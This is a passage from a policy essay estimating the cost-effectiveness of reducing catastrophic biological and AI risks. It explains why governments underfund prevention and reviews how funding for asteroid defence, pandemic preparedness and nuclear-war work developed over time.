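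These masks are meant to keep essential workers at work. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues warn in *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics* (2026) that mass labour shortages could cut off food and water. According to the 2025 version, disposable N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Yet most of the respirators in the US national stockpile are disposable, according to the Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025).

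Snyder-Beattie thinks 30 million respirators, enough for America's vital workers, would cost under $500 million. That is less than $17 each, but most now sell for $20 to $80. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* suggests that steady orders might bring the price down. Shelf life matters as much as price. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a respirator lasts 20 years in storage, but a footnote in *The four pillars* gives the typical recommendation as about five years.

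The tests also leave out human behaviour. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND Corporation study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), judges that respirators and air cleaning could plausibly protect the United States from a fast and lethal outbreak, but it assumes that officials would act swiftly and the public would widely comply. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear respirators properly if infection means death, but he thinks Covid-19 was too mild to motivate that effort.

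People won't know to wear masks against a disease that nobody has noticed. An airborne virus that, like HIV, caused no symptoms for years could infect most of the world before anyone fell ill. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Patel and colleagues propose sequencing aircraft wastewater at ten major international airports every day, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Snyder-Beattie thinks an initial detection programme would cost under $100 million a year, less than a hundredth of the $10.4 billion a year needed to run the nationwide observatory in Shulman and Thornley's programme.

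His target is a month's warning before most people have caught the disease. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the system has to raise the alarm by the time 0.1 per cent of the world, or 8 million people, have been infected. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) models three ways of finding a new disease. In the model, environmental sampling, which includes wastewater, was the fastest, but it lost its advantage when the disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms. It is therefore most useful against outbreaks without obvious symptoms. The researchers suggest small pilots to establish real costs and performance.

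The evidence is thinnest for far-UVC light, a form of ultraviolet that can kill airborne microbes in occupied rooms. It would interrupt transmission between people who share a building, without anyone having to wear anything. *The four pillars* mentions it as promising because buildings would need little refitting, but cites no trial in which it prevented infections. For workplaces, Patel and colleagues recommend air-cleaning equipment equivalent to changing the air 2.5 times an hour. In a room already ventilated at that rate, the equipment would halve the concentration of a pathogen, which is far less than the hundredfold reduction from a respirator. For pathogens that persist outdoors, they recommend only building and testing prototype safe rooms.

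These measurements describe equipment, but how much the equipment reduces catastrophic risk also depends on how likely an attack is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that warnings about attacks planned with AI still rest on limited evidence and that informed people disagree about them.

### The price of a percentage point

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent. According to 80,000 Hours, his team believes its plan could at least halve that chance, a cut of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The plan's physical defences would cost less than $1 billion by the end of 2027, but that figure excludes the drugs and vaccines the plan also relies on. The table compares this with other estimates.

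| Estimate | Spending | Points of risk removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie, physical defences | $1 billion | 0.5–1.5 | $0.7–2 billion |
| Lifland, AI safety | $3 billion | 0.1 | $30 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | $400 billion | 0.5 | $800 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400 billion | 0.1 | $4 trillion |
| 2017 biosecurity estimate, with Ord's 3% risk | $250 billion | 0.03 | $8.3 trillion |
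| Jones's main values, AI | $400 billion | 0.005 | $80 trillion |

The estimates range from under $1 billion to $80 trillion, and differences in the events and periods they cover explain little of that range. Snyder-Beattie contributed to two of them. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, he and Millett put the cost of a 1 per cent cut in biological risk at $250 billion, which they meant to be conservative. His newer plan implies $20 million, about 12,500 times less. He explains part of the change in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*. He used to think surviving the worst pathogens would take something like spacesuits and airlocks, but after running more numbers he now thinks existing respirators and good air filters may be enough.

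### What a government and a charity should each pay

If an event would kill 5 billion of 9 billion people, reducing its probability by one percentage point would prevent 50 million deaths on average, about 1.8 million of them American. The most that each institution should pay for that reduction depends on whose lives it counts and how much it will pay to save each one.

| Institution | Expected deaths prevented | Value per life | Break-even cost per point |
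|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.8 million Americans | $10 million | $18 trillion |
| UK government | 370,000 Britons | $2.5 million | $0.9 trillion |
| Global health charity | 50 million people | $4,500 | $225 billion |

The US government will pay over 2,000 times as much per life as the charity, but it counts only one person in 27, so it would pay about 80 times as much to reduce the risk by one percentage point. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the most the government would pay falls to about $6.5 trillion per point, still above the $4 trillion per point that their programme costs on cautious assumptions. The charity would reject that programme even if it reduced the risk by 0.5 points.

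Ord used a similar calculation to argue that the programme would badly fail a cost-benefit test in Britain, which has a fifth of America's population and values a life at about a fifth as much. His reasoning is right for a measure that protects the whole world, such as a safer AI system, because a small country pays the full cost and gets a small share of the benefit. But it overstates the cost of respirators, because a country with a fifth of the people needs only a fifth as many.

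For respirators too, the charity needs a much higher chance of success than the government does. If the government values a life at $10 million, a $1.5 billion stockpile is worth buying to save 150 Americans. A catastrophe that killed five in nine Americans would take 183 million lives, so the stockpile breaks even if it has a 1-in-1.2-million chance of averting that loss. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years would roughly double the chance required. A charity that can save a life for $4,500 could save 333,000 people with the same money, so the stockpile would need at least a 1-in-550 chance to match that.

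The charity's decision whether to buy respirators is close even on Snyder-Beattie's own numbers. If we spread a 1 per cent risk evenly over 50 years, the risk during a respirator's 20 years in storage is 0.4 per cent. If the respirators halve that risk, they have a 1-in-500 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is barely enough to justify buying them. If they last only five years, the chance drops to 1 in 2,000, which is too low.

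The US government is therefore underinvesting in protective equipment by its own standard, even if Snyder-Beattie is wrong by a factor of 1,000. It bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, 9 per cent of the 30 million he recommends. In the past it has spent most of its medical countermeasures budget on drugs and vaccines that each target one pathogen, according to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*.

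The same is harder to show for AI. The $10 billion of research in Shulman and Thornley's programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 chance in 180,000. But on Jones's main parameter values, $10 billion would lower it by only about a quarter as much, and no measurement shows which figure is closer to the truth. A global health charity that ignores both risks may not be making a mistake by its own standard.

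### Lifland's argument about priorities

Lifland, whose dissent Yglesias reported, asked whether existential risk would still be the top priority for someone who cares only about people and animals alive now. He estimated that saving one human life, or its equivalent in animal welfare, costs $375 through AI safety, $450 through animal welfare, $1,000 through biosecurity, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through global health.

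AI safety ranks first in the list, but its figure depends on an old estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1 per cent. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and used Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk, so $3 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. For biosecurity, he started with the 2017 estimate, which gives about $104,000 per life, 23 times the cost of saving a life through global health. He then divided that cost by 100 because he thought the original estimate was conservative and the same work would also save lives in smaller pandemics, which are much more likely. (Snyder-Beattie reports that the Center for Global Development puts the chance of another pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 within 25 years at about one half.) Lifland regards all these figures as uncertain by a factor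 of 10 to 100, so the order of the list means little.

For someone who counts only the living, a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people is more than half as bad as extinction, and Lifland assumed a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war this century. They could reasonably put nuclear war ahead of a less likely threat that would kill everyone. Counting future people strengthens the case for putting extinction first, because humanity would probably recover from the war. Lifland concluded that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people, or else relying on doubtful claims about how easily money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

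Lifland's figures probably overstate how much good spending on existential risk does. Over a century, most of the people alive today will die of other causes, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose, so a catastrophe in 2090 would take far fewer years of life from them than the calculation assumes. The next dollar may also do 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar from the first billion did. These points don't weaken the case for more government spending, because Lifland was asking where individuals and charities should put their time and money.

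### Thorstad's criticisms

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists greatly overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. One of his examples reworks the 2017 biosecurity estimate, which assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years and that the spending would lower biological risk in every century. Thorstad added the chance that something else ends humanity first, and let the spending affect only the present century. With a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost per year of life in the lowest-risk model rose from $31–$1,600 to $60,000–$3.1 million.

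Nearly all of that correction removes future lives, which a near-term institution never counted. The correction for people alive now is small. If someone has 40 years left to live and humanity faces a 20 per cent risk each century, the chance of a different catastrophe shortens those years by about 4 per cent on average. Thorstad's prediction that the world's population will shrink after this century does not affect those years.

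One of his results even reverses when only present people count. In the simplest model of *High risk, low reward*, every century is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, the expected value of all the centuries to come, so the project is worth

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

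The long-term value of removing a given fraction of the risk does not depend on how large the risk is, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to protect. Thorstad concludes that pessimists about the risk have no extra reason to reduce it. But for people alive now, the benefit of removing a fraction f of a risk r is f × r times the value of their remaining lives, which does not shrink as r grows. Doubling the risk therefore doubles what they should pay to remove the same fraction of it.

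Two of Thorstad's points affect near-term institutions. First, he suggests $100 per year of life as the benchmark for global health charities. By the 2017 estimate, saving a year of life costs at least $3,100 when only present people count, which is at least 31 times that benchmark. Second, in *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord gives too little evidence for a 3 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the risk per decade would be about 0.03 per cent. Pandemic defences could then achieve the 0.1-point cut in Shulman and Thornley's calculation only by also preventing disasters that humanity would survive.

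Critics reply that Thorstad overstates how sceptical most experts are, and that today's laboratories are a poor guide to what amateurs could do in 2085. Longer replies, such as *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, defend the value of the distant future, which does not change the near-term calculation.

### Work that could make things worse

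All these calculations assume that the work does no harm. The Soviet Union had a large plague research institute where, according to Snyder-Beattie, most of the scientists thought they were helping to prevent the disease. A smaller group there used their results to build weapons. Research that makes pathogens more transmissible, to learn which ones are dangerous, could also do harm, because pathogens have leaked from laboratories before. Some people who want more AI safety work are unsure whether past efforts, apart from bringing people into the field, have helped on balance.

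Even a moderate chance that a project will raise the risk greatly reduces its expected benefit. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is then 0.02 points, and the cost per point is five times what supporters believe if they assume the project will lower the risk. Respirators are among the purchases least likely to backfire, since an attacker could learn very little from a stockpile of them. A stockpile might even discourage an attack by making a biological weapon less likely to work.

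## Why institutions spend less than their own interests justify

By its own standard, the US government should have bought far more respirators than it has. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have suggested several reasons why a government might pass up such a bargain. Some should weaken as people learn more about the risks, but others would remain even if everyone knew the exact probabilities.

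### Benefits that go to other people

Preventing a catastrophe benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) calls such prevention a public good for the whole world and later generations, and expects markets and governments to provide far too little of it.

Suppose country A has twice as many people as country B, and a single catastrophe threatens both. Six measures would each lower the risk and cost $10 billion. The table shows what each measure is worth, in billions of dollars, if the countries adopt the most effective ones first.

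| Measure | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Second | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Third | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fifth | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Sixth | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Together the countries should buy the first five measures, for $50 billion. If each considers only its own citizens, A will buy two and no one will buy the other three. B would buy the first measure if it were alone, but it spends nothing because it knows A will buy that measure anyway. If they shared the cost of all five in proportion to their benefits, A would pay about $33 billion and B about $17 billion. A therefore underfunds by about $13 billion and B by the full $17 billion.

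A still gains by acting alone, because it spends $20 billion and gets $45 billion in benefits. Likewise, the programme that Shulman and Thornley propose for the United States is worth its cost to Americans even if no other country contributes.

B gets $22.5 billion of benefit without paying anything, which makes a treaty harder to agree on. If B paid its proportional share of all five measures, its net gain would fall to $17.8 billion, so it would refuse. Both countries would gain from a treaty under which A paid $40 billion and B paid $10 billion. A large country may therefore have to pay more than its share to get an agreement.

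Better information would raise spending without solving this problem. If both countries learned that the measures were twice as valuable as they had thought, A would buy five. The sixth would be worth $12 billion to the two countries together but only $8 billion to A, so neither country would buy it.

However, the missing respirators must have a domestic cause, because neither spillovers nor neglect of future generations can explain them. A spends exactly the right amount by its own national standard, and too little only by a standard that also includes B's citizens. The US has too few respirators even by its national standard, which excludes future generations. A US stockpile would mainly protect Americans, so foreign free riding cannot explain the shortfall.

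### What voters reward

A four-year presidential term covers only a fifth of the life of a respirator that lasts 20 years. If voters judge presidents by what they can see, preparing for disasters may be a poor way to win elections.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly all of America's 3,141 counties, they collected the incumbent party's vote share, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

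They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, recent damage and how the president's party had done there at the previous election. The party did better than usual in counties that had received more relief than usual. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person won it about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

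They also estimated what the neglected spending was worth. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1 per cent higher, its damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower. National damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1 per cent increase everywhere would save about $49.4 million. It would cost $6.7 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar in one cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so the total return is about $15 per dollar if interest is 4 per cent a year and the defences wear out at 6 per cent a year.

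As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, this is an average, and the next dollar would probably save less. The average may also be too high, because the calculation applies the 0.105 per cent saving to damage in the whole country. Only 35 per cent of the county records show any preparedness spending, and a 1 per cent increase would add nothing where spending is zero. Even if only a third of the saving is real, a dollar would still return about $5.

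Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and finished within a single presidential term, so delayed benefits alone do not explain why voters ignore preparedness. Relief in the last year before an election had much the same effect as relief over three years, so voters did not have especially short memories. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it went to shared needs, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such spending.

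Later surveys suggest that voters care more about prevention than their votes imply. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. The federal government has spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 adults and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would put relief first.

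Gilens and colleagues then described a governor running for re-election after raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for disaster policy. Spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Because people may not vote the way they answer surveys, the researchers also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures on disaster prevention before voters at general elections. Nine passed, or 82 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to voters this way. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't care about prevention.

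These findings are compatible with the election results if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done, whereas most residents of a real county never learn that somebody has strengthened a levee. Healy and Malhotra report one hint that publicity helps. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and it worked openly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

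This cause of underspending should therefore weaken if voters and officials get better information. Living through a disaster seems to help less. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had done so were no keener on preparedness than anyone else. Telling respondents that preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion raised the average amount they would give to preparedness, but only by about $5 million, from $44 million. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called them the top priority.

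All this evidence concerns storms, floods and other disasters that most voters survive. The electoral incentive to prevent extinction is presumably even weaker, since no voters would be left to punish a president who failed to prevent it.

### Events that nobody has lived through

Overfishing is a standard example of the tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by taking a little more of a shared resource until there is none left. But people can see the catch shrinking, and many communities have learned to agree on limits. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that rare catastrophes are a different kind of problem because they give people no such chance to learn. If the risk of a global catastrophe is 1.85 per cent per decade, someone who lives for 80 years has an 86 per cent chance of never seeing one, and anyone who does see one may not survive to apply the lesson.

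Wiener, an American law professor, draws on two findings from psychology. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1973 by playing people lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly chose the one with the famous names. No examples of a global catastrophe come to mind, so people may underestimate the risk of one.

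People also respond weakly to large numbers of deaths. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000, eleven times as many, if it threatened 290,000.

Neither experiment was about catastrophic risk, and neither showed that these habits of thought reduce government budgets. The same habits can also increase spending. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security may have received too much attention after the September 2001 attacks because they were so memorable. People who misjudge risks may spend heavily on preventing a repeat of the last disaster and very little on preventing one that has never happened.

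Experts usually worry less than the public about familiar dangers, but Wiener observes that they worry more about rare catastrophes. He thinks the best argument for acting in advance is that we cannot learn from experience, rather than that the risks are uncertain. More years without a catastrophe won't correct the public's judgement and may make it worse, but an agency that has to calculate the risk can do better.

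### Officials who disagree or never have to ask

Often nobody has to make that calculation. American agencies have long had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations they propose, but this requirement does not oblige them to look for worthwhile measures that nobody has proposed. In 2022 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess several global catastrophic risks. This gives officials estimates but does not commit anyone to spend money on the results.

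Officials who estimate the risk of a catastrophe will reach very different figures, and the way they settle their differences can lower spending. Suppose three officials put the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 per cent. A government that trusted them equally would act on the average, 1.85 per cent. If it used the middle estimate instead, it would treat the risk as less than a third of that. And if all three had to approve the spending, the official with the lowest estimate would effectively set the limit.

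Research might narrow the disagreement, but probably not soon. Forecasters normally earn trust by being right, and the Global Priorities Institute asks how anyone can reward accuracy about events that the forecasters may not live to see. Forecasters' short-term records did not settle the disagreement about extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Institutional reform looks more promising. A government could require its agencies to assess these risks regularly and average the estimates, instead of waiting for agreement. It could also start with measures worth their cost at any of the estimates, such as defences that would pay for themselves in ordinary pandemics.

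### Risks that competitors impose on everyone

Companies and governments can also create the danger themselves. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can make an extra $100 billion by releasing a product before it finishes testing, and the early release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. That is 500,000 deaths on average, a loss of $500 billion at $1 million per life. But the owners' expected loss is only 1 in 10,000 of the company's value, or $100 million. If the company has ten directors who each value their own life at $10 million, the danger to them adds less than $10,000. The company therefore expects to gain almost $100 billion from an early release, even though the expected harm to the world is about five times as large.

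Making the company legally liable would hardly change this, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to make it pay anything. Wiener calls this problem underdeterrence and counts it among the reasons societies neglect such risks.

Competition makes restraint harder. If the company waits to finish its tests, a rival may release a similar product first, take the $100 billion and expose the world to the danger anyway. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and countries racing to build advanced AI may cut corners for this reason.

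They also describe a "winner's curse", which could cause trouble even if every developer cared about the whole world. The developers most likely to go ahead are those who most underestimate the danger. Suppose five developers independently assess a technology that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. With ten developers it is 89 per cent. A rule that lets any developer go ahead thus has the same flaw as a rule that requires every official to approve safety spending, because both leave the decision to the person who sees the least danger.

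Developers who shared their test results would make fewer of these mistakes. But the company in the example has made no mistake about the odds, so better information would not stop it. Regulation could, if it applied to all the company's rivals, including those in other countries.

### Whether richer societies will buy enough safety

Growth theory gives more reason for hope, because people should be willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while staying alive matters at least as much. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) built a model in which existential risk first rises with technology and then falls as people become rich enough to control it. They call this path the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

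In the model, A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. One planner decides for all of humanity what fraction x they actually consume, and they give up the rest for safety. Consumption C and the yearly risk of catastrophe δ are

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. The exponent α measures how quickly technology makes the world more dangerous, and β how strongly giving up consumption reduces the danger. The planner maximises people's expected satisfaction over time, counting later satisfaction for less. An extra dollar of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

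If γ is 1.5, a society four times as rich gets only half as much satisfaction from consuming another 1 per cent. When people are poor, the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the risk grows at α times the growth rate of technology, g. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts cutting x. In the long run the risk falls each year by a proportion of

(β − α) × (γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × g

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with g at 2 per cent, α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5. In their simulation, the risk is now about 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. It eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it would take more than 170 years to halve. Even with an ideal planner, humanity has only a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever.

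The result holds only if γ is greater than 1, as many economists estimate. Otherwise, rich people continue to value further growth so much that the planner never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The result also requires β to be greater than α, which means that society could lower the risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. Finally, it assumes that the danger comes from having advanced technologies. If the danger comes from inventing them, it would be safest to stop inventing them, and faster growth could either raise or lower the total risk.

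By far the most important assumption is that policy is close to optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where it isn't, in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable whatever technology does. The risk in year t is A / (1 + t)^2, where A is the level of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the yearly risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. If A grows like the square of 1 + t, the yearly risk never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that faster growth makes extinction more likely in a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce the risk.

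The model has a single planner who knows the probabilities and has no rivals, free-riding neighbours or elections to win. It therefore leaves out every cause of underspending discussed so far, and cannot be used to predict whether any of them will fade. It also does not imply that governments spend too little today, since the planner in the simulation gives up nothing for safety for another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this delay is unappealing, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal. The delay would disappear if the first dollars spent on safety were effective enough, and that change would not alter the long-run results.

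According to the *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 version answers that objection by making risk depend directly on technology, but it still assumes an ideal planner.

Some evidence supports the general trend. Three centuries ago nobody spent anything on preventing human extinction. According to Ord, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk by 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because that figure leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that growth models of this kind seem consistent with the data, but spending could still be far too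 low even after rising for centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that faster growth usually makes humanity safer, because it shortens the dangerous period. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the stronger claim that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high. Still, rising wealth corrects underspending slowly. At 2 per cent growth, incomes take 35 years to double, and many people who worry about AI expect the danger much sooner.

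### Matching remedies to causes

Information and visible disasters change what people believe, so they are most effective against ignorance and neglect. Free-riding and racing call for rules that bind everyone involved. The table includes later generations, although their interests count only under the all-generations standard.

| Cause | Information | A visible disaster | Institutional reform | Treaties |
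|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries share the benefits | Raises spending, but free-riding continues | May bring countries to the table | Little effect | Main remedy, though large countries may have to pay extra |
| Later generations share the benefits | Little effect | Little effect | Could commit future governments to spend | Future people cannot sign |
| Voters don't reward preparation | Helps if voters and officials hear about it | Helps, but may fade within two years | Could protect budgets between disasters | Little effect |
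| People misjudge unprecedented events | Helps somewhat | Helps, but may draw money to the last disaster | Can require agencies to calculate the risk | Little effect |
| Officials disagree or never assess the risk | Helps slowly | May settle the argument about one risk | Main remedy | Could create shared assessments |
| Competitors put everyone at risk | Prevents mistakes, but leaves the incentive | Builds support for rules | Main remedy within one country | Main remedy between countries |

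## How fast the gap closed for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

Governments and foundations have spent money for decades to reduce the risks from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. That is long enough to see how soon funding followed the warnings, whether it achieved what its backers wanted, and whether it lasted.

The table covers the same points for each risk. Experts have "established" a risk once published research or an official panel has made the main case for taking it seriously. "Serious money" means a dedicated programme costing at least a few million dollars a year, or a large one-off sum.

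| Risk | Experts established it | First serious money | Stated target | Result | Did spending last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km | 1980–1994 | 1998, about $4 million a year | Find 90% by 2008 | Met by 2011 | Yes |
| Asteroids over 140 m | 2003 | 2012, $20 million a year | Find 90% by 2020 | 45% by 2025 | Yes, and it grew to about $200 million a year |
| Pandemics | 1992 | 2002, about $940 million a year in US grants to health departments | Raise an extra $10.5 billion a year worldwide (set in 2022) | Missed | No, it rises and falls with outbreaks |
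| Nuclear war | 1983, for its global effects | 1983–84 from foundations, 1991 from the US government | MacArthur Foundation: a more stable nuclear order by 2025 | Abandoned in 2021 | Foundation money fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021 |

These dates involve some judgement. If the asteroid risk was clear by 1980, the first programme came 18 years later, but if it became clear only in 1994, the delay was four years.

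Rising spending also doesn't prove that a gap is closing. If a government spends $10 million on a risk when $30 million would be justified, the gap is $20 million. If spending then doubles while the risk and the justified amount both triple, the gap grows to $70 million. Targets are therefore a useful second measure, although a funder can set one that is too easy or impossible to meet.

### Asteroids

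In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. About ten years later, geologists identified the crater in Mexico. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. Astronomy (2025) reports that some left scars larger than Earth and calls the event a wake-up call for Congress and NASA.

In 1998 NASA began a ten-year search for 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, roughly the size that could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, a fifth of the estimated total. NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year and passed 90 per cent by 2011, about three years late. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that 874 have been found and an estimated 50 remain, so the search is about 95 per cent complete.

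The effort cost NASA roughly $50 million up to 2011. None of the large asteroids found so far threatens Earth, and the share still undiscovered has dropped from 80 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than the others, the chance of a large unforeseen impact has fallen by about 93 per cent.

Smaller asteroids took longer. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but provided no money for the search. Dreier (2019) notes in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that for the next five years NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. Spending rose about 42-fold between 2009 and 2019. In the table, DART is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft that NASA built to crash into an asteroid and change its orbit.

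| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | DART | Searches and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | – | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | – | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | – | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 7.8 | – | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | – | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | – | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | – | 40 |
| 2016 | 50 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 60 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 157 | 98 | 59 |

The case for searching for asteroids was as good in 2005 as in 2012, so Dreier, who works on space policy at the Planetary Society, looks to politics to explain the growth in funding. In 2010 the White House cancelled a return to the Moon and began to consider asteroids as a destination for astronauts. In the same budget, NASA asked for five times as much money to find them. When it asked to double the funding for 2014, it was hoping to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts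 to visit. Both times, NASA linked the request to its astronaut plans in its budget documents. But it also cited a 2010 National Research Council report that recommended more funding, so the astronaut programme may not fully explain the requests.

The Chelyabinsk meteor seems to have mattered less. It was 18 metres across and injured more than 1,000 people when it exploded over the Russian city in February 2013, but the White House had already settled on the higher budget request for 2014. Congress began to fund the DART mission before NASA formally proposed it, and Dreier thinks this was probably because a laboratory in Maryland needed the work.

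The DART test succeeded in 2022, when a spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The European spacecraft Hera reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed a crater as wide as one face of Dimorphos, according to the *Newsletter December 2026* from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre (2026). But a successful test does not provide a standing defence, and The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that, according to space officials, humanity currently has no way to deflect the thousands of mid-sized asteroids that nobody is tracking.

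NASA has found 11,373 asteroids over 140 metres and estimates that 14,000 are still undiscovered. Many of the undiscovered ones are as dark as charcoal or hidden by the Sun's glare. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, will look for their heat instead of the light they reflect. For years it competed for funding with missions designed purely for science, and lost each time. It moved forward only after planetary defence got its own line in NASA's budget.

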